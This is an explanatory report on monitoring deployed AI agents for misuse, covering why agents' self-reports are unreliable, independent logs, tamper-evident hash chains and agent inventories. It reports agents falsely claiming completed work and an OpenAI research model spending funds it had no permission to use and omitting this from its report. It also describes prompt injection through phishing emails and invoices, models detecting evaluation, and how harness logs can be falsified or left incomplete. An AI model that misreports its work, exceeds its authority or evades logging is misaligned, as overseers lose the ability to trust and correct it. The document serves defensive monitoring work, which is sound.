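# Monitoring deployed AI systems for misuse without relying on their self-reports

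## What is monitored, and why the system's own account is not enough

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what the system does once an organisation has put it to work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a system as deployed once it enters at least partial working operation, and counts any kind of measurement as monitoring, continuous or not.

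An organisation looking for misuse can ask the system what it did, or read what it wrote while working. Answers, summaries, written reasoning and log entries that the system produces are all self-reports. The organisation can also check a bank's ledger or a database's log, which are independent records if the system cannot write, alter, delete or suppress the entries. Self-reports are easy to collect and read, but several studies from 2026 found them wrong so often that they make poor evidence on their own.

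### The parts of a deployed system

Most current systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot pay a bill or delete a file. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six national cyber security agencies list the other parts of the system as tools, outside data sources, memory, planning routines and the privileges that let the system act. Most systems also have standing instructions that accompany every task, such as "pay invoices that match a purchase order". The system's privileges usually work through credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to other software.

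An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often many in sequence, without a person approving each one. Usually one organisation, the provider, supplies the model or AI service, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own operations.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay suppliers. An invoice arrives by email, and the mail server can log the sender and the time. The agent's software combines the invoice with the standing instructions and any notes from memory, then sends everything to the provider's model. The company and the provider can each keep a copy. The model outputs a request to look up the purchase order. Ordinary software runs the lookup, and the purchasing database can log the query and the credential used. The amounts match, so the model outputs reasoning that says so and a request to pay £4,200. If the company requires every tool call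 to pass through a gateway, the gateway can record the request or refuse it. The bank moves the money and records the transfer in its ledger. The agent then saves a note to memory and messages the accounts department that the invoice is paid.

The reasoning, the memory note and the closing message are self-reports. The other traces come from software outside the model, though the deployer still has to check whether the agent has access to them. Each trace is also incomplete. The ledger shows that £4,200 went to a certain account, but not why. The provider's copy of the conversation shows what led to the request, but not whether the bank carried it out.

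### Where misuse starts

Misuse is harmful or unauthorised use of an AI system, and it can start with a user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

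Misuse can also start with an outsider who hijacks the system. For example, an attacker writes instructions into a phishing email, and an agent that monitors the mailbox follows them and downloads malware. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks that redirect an AI system through instructions hidden in material it reads.

A system can also exceed its authority when no bad actor is involved. An agent with the goal of keeping a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they force restarts.

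These scenarios are invented, but they point to a real difficulty in reading logs afterwards. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's overly broad privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. Every action runs under the trusted agent's identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and the attack is detected late. Payments to a fraudster and to a supplier can leave near-identical entries. To tell them apart, an investigator has to trace what caused the agent to act.

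### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release, but Rao and colleagues explain why the results only partly carry over to real use. Most tests run in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different behaviour on different occasions, so one harmless run does not guarantee that the next will be harmless. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not.

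A provider tests a model, perhaps with sample tools. The deployer then connects it to a particular mailbox, a purchasing database and a real bank account, a combination the provider has not tested.

Even a developer can miss problems in its own model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the means to intervene, pause or roll back.

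### Four reasons a self-report can be wrong

**The system can be mistaken.** Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund while the database has no record of it. He analysed 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents on a benchmark that checks the final state of the environment. In 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed (36%), the agent's closing message claimed success. The share was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Only one of the three domains had such a check, and Advani wants evidence from more domains with one before concluding that the check caused the difference.

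A report can also mislead even when the agent performed every step behind it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request (the formal proposal to add the code to the project) was tracking a different branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, so the work never reached the pull request. Overstated success accounted for 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims in that study.

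**The system lacks access to the facts.** The bank's software might accept the £4,200 payment request and reject the transfer an hour later. The agent's message would then be false, though reasonable given the information it had. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) offers some experimental evidence. Researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments, although the true state of the task had not changed. The researchers made both changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

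The same problem arises within a single system when an agent hands work to subagents, because it may have only their reports to rely on. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that Anthropic acknowledges its model Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims to users unverified. Agents are also unreliable about their own tools and working environment. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failures, found agents misreporting their own actions in 10.3% of cases, their working environment in 3.2% and their tools or capabilities in 3.1%. Because the study covers only failures that users chose to write about, these percentages show the mix of complaints rather than how often agents misreport.

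**Someone has manipulated the system.** An attacker who can redirect an agent's actions can also redirect its reports about them. Hidden text in a fraudulent invoice could tell the agent to make a payment and send the accounts department a routine-looking message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a compromised agent can leak data or disable defences while appearing to function normally. They also warn that attackers may alter or forge messages between components. An accurate report could therefore be changed before anyone reads it. The agencies give no figures for how often either happens.

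**The system misrepresents what it did.** Its report departs from information it had, in a way that serves some end, such as avoiding shutdown or a new restriction. Of the four reasons, only this one requires anything like deception, so the other three would apply even to a perfectly candid system.

According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an internal OpenAI research model needed test currency for a training task on 26 June 2026. When it couldn't get any by the normal route, it spent funds from an account it had no permission to use. The currency had no monetary value, and the model was not a deployed product. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether the spending was ethical, but its final report left out where the funds had come from. OpenAI discovered the incident only on 25 September. The model's report alone does not show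 whether the omission was concealment or just a bad summary.

Monitoring often doesn't require knowing a system's motive for a false report. *MCAIR* (2026) defines an unfaithful completion report without reference to motive. The execution score E is 1 if the record supports completion and 0 if it does not. The report score R is 1 if the final report claims completion and 0 if it does not. The report is unfaithful when E is less than R, that is, when E is 0 and R is 1. If an agent fails and admits the failure, both scores are 0 and the report counts as faithful.

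Smyth and colleagues took the same approach with twelve recent models. They asked agents to review sets of files and report the scope of their review, then checked the recorded tool calls to see which files they had opened. The test was lenient, since one line unique to a file was enough to count that file as opened. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

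A language model sorted the reports into categories, so some labels may be wrong, but counting the unopened files did not require that kind of judgement. The agents had the evidence in front of them, and no one had pressured or instructed them to conceal anything, so ignorance and manipulation are poor explanations. The study does not try to decide between error and misrepresentation.

Advani's evidence suggests that asking a second model to judge the agent's account is a weak remedy. He had five models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The judges relied on the confident wording of the agents' closing messages, which false reports of success also contain. Some of those judges are now old models, and newer ones may do better, but they would still be weak if they treated the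 agent's wording as evidence, because it is not a record of what the agent did.

A self-report is still worth keeping as a claim to check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. A mismatch gives investigators a place to start, and their next step depends on its cause. If the agent was hijacked, they need to look for the intruder, but if it made a mistake, its work may only need a better check.

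### Two public documents

Much of the public guidance on this subject comes from two 2026 documents. Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the first, NIST AI 800-4. They began with 23 papers and later expanded the list to 87. They also held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside specialists and a larger one for members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted workshop participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme.

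The result is six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

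Misuse falls mainly under security, with some overlap into compliance. On compliance, workshop participants remarked that many organisations do not watch for breaches of their terms of service. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 9 March 2026, describes the report's main contribution as documenting difficulties and reporting experts' views. One participant said of the basic difficulty, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The organisers did not record the workshops, so quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim. The literature search stopped in June 2025, before the agent intrusions of 2026.

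The second document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends practices for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May, having written it with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an agent that pays invoices unsupervised.

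Neither document measures how well any practice works. The NIST document collects problems, and the six agencies' document illustrates its advice with hypothetical scenarios. A deployer can learn from them what to worry about and what to try, but not what share of misuse a given control would catch.

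## Which records are independent of the system

A bank's ledger is better evidence of a payment than the agent's message about it, because the agent has no control over the ledger. Four questions test how much control a system has over a record of its actions:

- Who produces the record?
- Can the system alter or delete it?
- Can the system act without creating it?
- Can the system choose what appears in it?

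A record is fully independent if something outside the system produces it and the answers to the other three questions are no. The system includes the software that runs the model, so its logs are not independent. The table gives the usual answers, ordered roughly from the weakest record to the strongest, though a particular installation may differ.

| Record | Who produces it | Can the system alter or delete it? | Can it act without creating it? | Can it choose what appears? |
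|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final summary | The model | Yes, until someone else saves a copy | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasoning | The model | Not in a copy the provider holds | Yes | Yes |
| Logs from the agent's own process | The software running the model | Often | Yes | Partly |
| Gateway log | A gateway outside the agent | No, if another team runs it | Only by another route | Only the content of its requests |
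| Operating-system and network logs | The machine and the network | Yes, with administrator rights over them | Only where they do not look | Mostly no |
| Identity service's log | The service that grants permissions | No, unless it administers that service | Yes, while an earlier permission lasts | Only what it asks for |
| Outside service's log | A bank, mail provider or similar | No | Not on that service | Only the content of its requests |

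### What each record can show

The final summary fails all four tests. Written reasoning does slightly better if the provider keeps a copy, because an investigator can then be sure the model produced those words at that moment. But the model chose the words, and it can act without writing down a reason. A later section covers the research question of how closely written reasoning follows what drives a model's behaviour.

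Logs from the agent's own process look more like evidence than the model's self-reports do, because ordinary software writes them. This software, called the harness, also passes messages between the model and its tools and carries out the tool calls. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had an append-only log (one that can grow but not change), but the harness itself wrote it. The other thirteen had nothing comparable. Language models from two vendors read the source code and both classified every framework as failing, but human annotators did not recheck that result.

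A harness can omit things from the record without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for multiple calls or a badly formed call left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs. Those records contained nothing false and no sign that anything was missing.

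A gateway log avoids this problem if the agent cannot administer the gateway and has no other way out. Dai and colleagues enforced both conditions in 84 test runs. They confined each run to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy, a kind of gateway, and no connection bypassed it.

Even then, the log may lack the detail an investigator needs. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, note that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires audit records to include the requested action but does not require arguments such as the recipient. A log that shows "send payment" without an account number is little help in a fraud case. If the agent fills in a "purpose" field, that field is still a self-report, even though the gateway stores it.

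Operating-system logs can show which programs started and which files changed, and network logs show which machines exchanged data. Both can record activity that bypasses the gateway, but they often lack detail. For example, a network log of encrypted traffic shows the destination and volume but not the content.

Even a coarse record can reveal that a log is false. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before the model or the harness's log received it, so the model's account matched the log but both were wrong. The operating system had separately recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If an agent has administrator rights on a machine, though, the organisation needs to copy that machine's logs elsewhere as they are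 written.

The identity service's log records which permissions the service granted, to which account and when, but not whether the agent used them. One permission that lasts all day can cover hundreds of payments.

The identity service's log is most useful for checking approvals. In a hypothetical teaching example from Zhao and colleagues, company policy requires a person to use the identity service to approve each external email that has an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the identity service has no matching approval. If the service's log is complete, the email breaks the policy, because the only evidence of approval comes from the agent's own interface.

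The outside service usually has the best evidence that something happened. For example, the agent cannot move money without the bank recording it. But the bank records only the credential, the amount and the destination, and has no record of the invoice. In the teaching example, the finding that another email met the policy therefore rests on three records, each written by a different system. The agent's log names an approval, the identity service confirms that the approval covered that recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway shows that the same attachment was delivered to the same address.

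### How a log can reveal tampering

A log written independently of the AI system is still unreliable if someone can edit it later. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, which long predates AI agents.

It relies on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second text that matches a given hash.

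Call the log entries r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on. The logger starts from a fixed value, h_0. For each new entry, it joins the previous hash to the text of the entry and hashes the result:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

H is the hash function and || means "joined to". The logger stores h_i beside the entry. Each hash depends on the previous one, and therefore on every entry before it.

Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone changes the amount in entry 40. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will detect the edit because the new h_40 differs from the stored one. However, anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash from 40 to 100, and the altered log will then look consistent. So the logger has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else, because the recomputed h_100 will not match it.

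The less often the logger makes the copy, the more of the recent log someone could rewrite unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests making a copy after every privileged action in high-risk use and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

A secret key adds protection because an intruder without it cannot compute valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, and detected all 500 attempts. Mathematically, the chain should detect all such tampering while the key stays secret, so the test mainly confirms that the software works.

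Where to store the copy depends on whom the organisation distrusts. A company can guard against its own agent by using storage that another team controls. A regulator who doubts the company needs a copy that the company does not hold. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs an append-only log within its own trust domain, an outsider still has to trust the operator.

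The provider may already have an independent copy of calls to the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored versions of 708 calls, and every one matched their own copy.

A hash chain also has to work under rules about deleting personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, hashes a digest of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. The operator can erase the content after the retention period and still verify the chain.

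### What a valid chain leaves open

A valid chain, checked against a hash kept elsewhere, proves that nobody has altered the entries since the logger made that copy, but not that the entries were true when the logger wrote them. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain over its own record and then made it write a false record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers detected all 28 falsifications by comparing the harness's record with a second log written outside it.

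Zhao and colleagues prove that better cryptography cannot fix the omissions. Suppose an agent sends two emails in a month, both with approval. In a second version of that month, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, including the signatures and hashes. Any verdict based only on this log must therefore be the same in both versions, so the log cannot establish that the agent had approval for every email.

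Developers of these systems sometimes acknowledge the limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a hash-chained log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal because the log protects only the events that reach it.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect log entries made before an attacker takes over the logging machine. This method doesn't help if an agent controls its own logger, because there is no earlier period when the log could be trusted.

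### Finding missing records

Sequence numbers reveal some lost log entries. If a gateway numbers its entries and the archive holds 1041, 1042 and 1044, then entry 1043 once existed and someone should look for it.

*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes a standard in which the sender periodically transmits a signed block of hashes for recent messages. Each block gives the number of its first message and how many messages it covers, so the receiver can identify any that never arrived. Numbering restarts when the machine reboots, so each block also carries a session number that should rise with every reboot. According to the standard, frequent reboots can make it impossible to verify the order of messages. A gap also doesn't prove that a message was lost or deleted, because the sender may have routed it to a different archive.

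Sequence numbers do not help when a logger stops altogether, since a quiet hour and a stopped logger both produce no entries. A heartbeat is a message the logger sends on schedule even when it has nothing to report. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses one in CloudTrail, which logs activity in customers' accounts. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service delivers a signed file every hour containing hashes of that hour's logs and of the previous hourly file. If nothing happened, the file still arrives, with an empty list of logs. A missing file therefore needs an explanation, though a misconfigured storage folder or a service disruption can also cause one.

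*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) combines several of these methods in a general logging protocol. Each source numbers its records and counts the ones it has dropped, while the collector stores the latest sequence number and hash separately. When someone reads a period of the log, the protocol labels it "complete", "truncated", "tampered" or "gap". In tests, it detected all 500 alterations to stored records. But "complete" covers only activity that the software was set up to record, because an event that never reaches the logger gets no number and so leaves no gap in the sequence.

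### Three reported actions and five logged ones

Finding those events requires a comparison between two records with different writers. Suppose the payment agent reports that it looked up a purchase order, paid £4,200 and told the accounts department. The gateway shows five requests:

1. 10:02, look up the purchase order
2. 10:03, pay the supplier £4,200
3. 10:04, pay the supplier £4,200
4. 10:04, send a file to an address outside the company
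5. 10:05, message the accounts department

The investigator first matches entries by identifier, arguments and time. Requests 1, 2 and 5 match the report, leaving the second payment and the file unmatched.

The second payment may be a retry that the harness sent automatically, without informing the model, because the bank was slow to answer. Or the agent might have paid twice, by mistake or because someone had redirected it. The bank's ledger shows whether the money moved twice, which the gateway's log cannot show because it records only requests. If only one transfer went through, the retry did no harm; otherwise £4,200 needs recovering, and the provider's copy of the conversation will show whether the model generated the second request.

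The file has more possible explanations. Another program or an employee might have used the agent's account. The agent might have sent the supplier a routine payment notice and left it out of a short summary. More worryingly, the agent might have followed hidden instructions in the invoice to send out the company's supplier list.

The first useful record is the gateway's client identifier, if the gateway keeps one, because it shows which program made the request. If the agent made the request, the mail server's copy of the file shows whether the agent sent a payment notice or the supplier list. The provider's copy of the conversation then shows what the model had read just before it sent the file.

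The teaching example about emails has a similar mismatch. A signed agent log verifies correctly and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. Several senders could have used the account, so Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the agent sent the fourth. They recommend that the gateway record the sending client in future.

The comparison should also run in the other direction, from the agent's report to the gateway's log. If the agent reports an action that is missing from the log, either the action did not happen or it bypassed the gateway. Auditors test company accounts in both directions too, checking that recorded transactions occurred and that the books include every transaction.

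Software can do much of the matching. Dai and colleagues compared harness records with an outside log, using rules they had fixed before the runs began. They found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

In an earlier, less accurate test on different records, the method found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run is never sent back to the model, so it was missing from that part of the outside log. The researchers cut the false alarms to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records. All the runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method still needs testing on long business processes.

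One well-supported exception can disprove a claim such as "a person approved every external email", but confirming the claim is much harder because it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records. If a log is missing, the investigator may not be able to settle the question. In the teaching example, the identity service lost an hour of its log when the company moved its storage, and one email has no surviving approval. Calling this a violation would be a mistake, because the approval may have been recorded in the lost hour.

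### What the six agencies recommend

Several recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners fit the four tests. They advise organisations to isolate agents in environments with no write access to logs, so that the agents cannot directly alter or delete them. Judging by the audit of sixteen frameworks, most harnesses do not provide this by default, so the deployer has to add a log that the harness does not write.

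An agent without write access to a log can still ask another program to delete it. The agencies therefore recommend holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person reviews and approves it. In their example of the insider who asks an update agent to clean up the firewall logs, the patch could go ahead while the deletion waited. The reviewer would need to know who made the original request, because the update agent's own credentials would appear sufficient.

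The agencies advise deployers to check agents' reports against system logs, but leave the method of comparison to the deployer. They also recommend alerts when an agent's behaviour departs from its stated intentions. One obstacle they mention is that tools may operate outside the monitored part of the system, in which case the deployer also needs the tools' logs. Another is that agents produce long and repetitive logs.

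Legal duties to keep logs may not make those logs independent of the system either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### When an accurate log misleads

A log can pass every test of independence and still mislead investigators. In the earlier example of the compromised procurement agent, the attacker never tampers with the logs, and every entry is correct. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy, and the later section on permissions explains the problem.

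AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* states that a validated log lets a customer assert that particular credentials performed a particular activity. The log does not establish who held those credentials, who or what was directing the holder, or for what purpose.

More detailed approvals can solve part of this problem. Suppose the company requires a person to approve each payment through the identity service, and each approval includes the amount and the destination account. If an attacker then redirects the agent to a different account, the payment will have no matching approval, and ordinary matching will detect it. A person can approve a list of payments at once, so this control does not require a separate prompt for each one.

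This fails if the attacker deceives the person as well. A convincing invoice with a fraudulent account number could get a genuine approval, and the records from the identity service, the gateway and the bank would all match. Zhao and colleagues caution that neither a confirmation nor a formal approval shows what the person understood. The investigator would have to check where the invoice came from and when the supplier's bank details changed, or phone the supplier.

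### Why self-reports are still useful

The evidence partly supports the objection that the preceding argument undervalues the agent's own account, which is often the quickest way to find out what went wrong. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to identify the fault that an agent had been working on. The models succeeded in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs when they could read the harness's record, but none exceeded 17% when they had only the finished code.

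Self-reports can also explain why an agent acted. A gateway records that an agent opened a customer's file, and the agent's reasoning may mention a refund request, which the investigator can look up. If an agent admits to an unauthorised payment, the investigator has good reason to check the ledger at once, although the admission could be wrong.

A reassuring report does not justify closing the inquiry, because the agent could have written the same report after misusing its access. Reading the report carefully offers limited protection. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked the same three models whether anyone had altered them. Two models flagged 49% of the altered records. The third flagged 85%, but also 42% of the untouched ones. A majority vote of human readers caught 37% of the altered records.

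Omissions were even harder to detect. When the researchers asked two of the models directly whether a record was faithful, neither could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Newer models may notice more of the clumsy changes. But a record with a clean omission can contain exactly the same text as an honest record of a shorter run, in which case no reader could detect the omission from the record alone.

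## Knowing which AI systems are running and what they can reach

A company can compare an agent's report with the bank's ledger only if it knows that the agent exists. Security teams use the term asset visibility to mean knowing which systems an organisation has and knowing enough about each to manage its risks. For AI systems, this requires a list of approved systems, a way to find the systems that are actually running, and knowledge of what each can reach. An organisation may be good at one of these and bad at the others.

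Lists of approved systems often lag behind use. US federal agencies have to report their AI uses every year. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration failed to publish its inventories from 2021 through 2024. In inventories for fiscal year 2022, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Lists also age quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that 11 agencies listed 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. A 2023 list that nobody updated would have covered at most about half of the 2024 total, although better reporting may explain some of the growth.

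Discovery means searching for systems instead of waiting for someone to declare them. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, an October 2022 order to US civilian agencies, requires an automated search every seven days for devices with a network address. It excludes software services that another company manages and short-lived assets such as containers (packaged programs that may run for only minutes). AI agents often run in both, so an agency could follow the order and still miss many of them.

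Even a complete list of AI systems may omit what each one can reach. Akamai's *API Security Risks in Public Sector*, a security vendor's survey, reports that 52% of organisations had a full inventory of their APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange requests and data) but did not know which ones returned sensitive data. Only 23% had a full inventory and knew which APIs returned sensitive data. Netskope's *Federal AI Security Playbook* (2026) describes an agency's inventory of AI uses as also a map of what attackers could target, but this is true only if the entries list what each system can reach. An entry such as "summarises public comments" does not show which databases the system can open.

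### What an inventory entry should contain

An entry for the invoice agent from the earlier example might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, by name |
| Purpose | Pay invoices that match a purchase order |
| Model and version | Provider, model name, exact version, date of last change |
| Tools | Read the invoices mailbox, look up purchase orders, request payments |
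| Credentials | One service account and one bank key (their names, never the secrets themselves) |
| Effective reach | All mail in the invoices mailbox, every table in the purchasing database, payments up to £10,000 |
| Subagents | May start two at a time, to read long invoices |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |

The version matters because a description of one version may not fit the next. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. The expiry date forces someone to decide whether the agent is still needed. Without one, an agent can keep its credentials long after its project ends.

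The person who sets up the agent can fill in most fields, but the information on effective reach has to come from the systems that grant access. Effective reach is everything the agent's credentials permit, including permissions that nobody meant it to use. The invoice agent has only a tool for looking up purchase orders, but its database account might also be able to read supplier contracts. Anyone who hijacked the agent or stole the credential might then be able to read those contracts.

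An agent's reach also grows over time. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this authority drift. An agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, a developer adds a tool to solve an immediate problem, or someone grants broad access because it is quicker to set up. Nobody reviews the total. Kovalsky works for Netskope, which has a commercial interest in the problem, but his main example is a real theft. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. They used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations. A customer whose inventory listed Drift only as "chat agent, sales team" could not have used that entry to work out how much data was at risk.

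In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, Roy Katmor, head of the security company Orchid, recommends adding the agent's observed behaviour to its inventory entry. The organisation can then compare what it approved with what the agent does.

### Five ways to find running systems

The identity service is a good place to start, because its log of granted permissions can reveal agents that employees have connected to company mail or files. Some platforms also add agents to the customer's identity directory automatically. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes this for agents built in two Microsoft products, Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. Agents built elsewhere may not appear in the directory. If an agent uses an employee's login, its activity looks like the employee's.

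Outbound network traffic can reveal an agent that has no grant of its own. If an office computer contacts a model provider every few minutes all night, software is probably sending the requests, not a person. But encryption hides what the computer sent, and an agent in a supplier's cloud may never use the company's network. Kovalsky adds that many inspection tools cannot interpret traffic in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

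Administrators can also query the company's cloud and software accounts for deployed models, scheduled jobs and connected applications. This works only for accounts the company knows about. A scheduled job may have an uninformative name like "nightly-sync", so someone has to read its code to learn that it calls a model.

Endpoint scans search laptops and servers for agent software, running programs and model files. They cannot cover devices the company does not manage, and they can miss a program that starts and finishes between scans. An agent that runs on a provider's website may leave nothing on the laptop except browser history.

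Billing records can show AI services that employees bought without approval, such as a model subscription on an expense claim. They don't cover free services or new AI features in software the company already pays for. They also appear only after the purchase and don't show what the AI system can reach.

### Systems that these searches miss

All five methods can miss agents inside purchased software. Suppose the supplier of the company's accounting package adds an agent that drafts and sends payment reminders. The package already has access to the customer list, its traffic goes to the same address as before, and the price does not change. The company may learn about the agent only from the release notes or a new switch in the settings. It can use its contracts to require suppliers to give notice of such features, and it can check the settings after each major update.

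Staff who use personal accounts are harder to track. If an employee downloads a supplier list and gives it to an agent on a personal subscription at home, the company's records may show the download but nothing after it. The provider has a record of the use, but may not know that the work belongs to the company. Banning such use may just lead staff to hide it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises organisations not to shut down experimentation, and to assign every agent an owner and review its permissions when it is created.

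An agent may also start subagents that finish within minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see these subagents or the chains of delegation behind them. A weekly scan will almost certainly miss a subagent that runs for four minutes, and approving each one separately would be impractical. The organisation can instead approve the parent agent's right to create subagents and have the software that launches them log each launch and the parent's identifier.

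Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on private hardware, with no provider keeping a copy of the conversation, no subscription and no traffic to a known model service. If the hardware belongs to the company, an endpoint scan may find the model files. Otherwise, the company can observe an agent running on the model only when the agent uses a company service, where it may look like an ordinary employee or program.

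### Comparing the register with what is running

Reconciliation means comparing the register, which is the list of approved agents, with the agents that the searches found. Suppose the register lists 70 agents, the searches found 80, and 62 are in both.

- S \ R, the agents in S but not in R, are running but unregistered: 80 - 62 = 18.
- R \ S, the agents in R but not in S, are registered but not seen: 70 - 62 = 8.

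Each of the 18 unregistered agents needs an owner and a review, or someone has to shut it down. Many will be harmless, such as a script that an analyst wrote to sort her own mail. Reviewers should start with the agents that have the widest reach.

The eight agents that the searches did not find may be retired, idle between jobs, or running somewhere the searches do not cover. Any retired agents should have their credentials revoked. If the owners confirm that five of the eight are running, the searches missed five of the 67 registered agents in use, or about 7%. The searches probably missed a larger share of unregistered agents, which tend to be harder to find.

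For the 62 agents in both sets, the organisation compares the access each register entry allows with the access the agent's account actually has. For example, an invoice agent needs attention if its register entry allows it to read one mailbox but its account can now read twelve.

### Estimating how many agents both searches missed

The 80 agents came from two searches. A review of identity-service grants found 60 and an analysis of network traffic found 50, with 30 appearing in both. The overlap can be used to estimate how many agents both searches missed.

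The traffic analysis found 30 of the 60 agents with grants, which is half. If it also found half of all the agents, then its 50 agents are half of the total:

N = 60 x 50 / 30 = 100

The organisation has seen 80 of an estimated 100 AI systems, so about 20 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

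The formula assumes that the searches are statistically independent, meaning that an agent found by the first is as likely as any other to turn up in the second. That assumption often fails because both searches find the same conspicuous agents. An agent that the IT department set up probably has a formal grant and regular traffic on the office network, while an agent on a personal laptop has neither.

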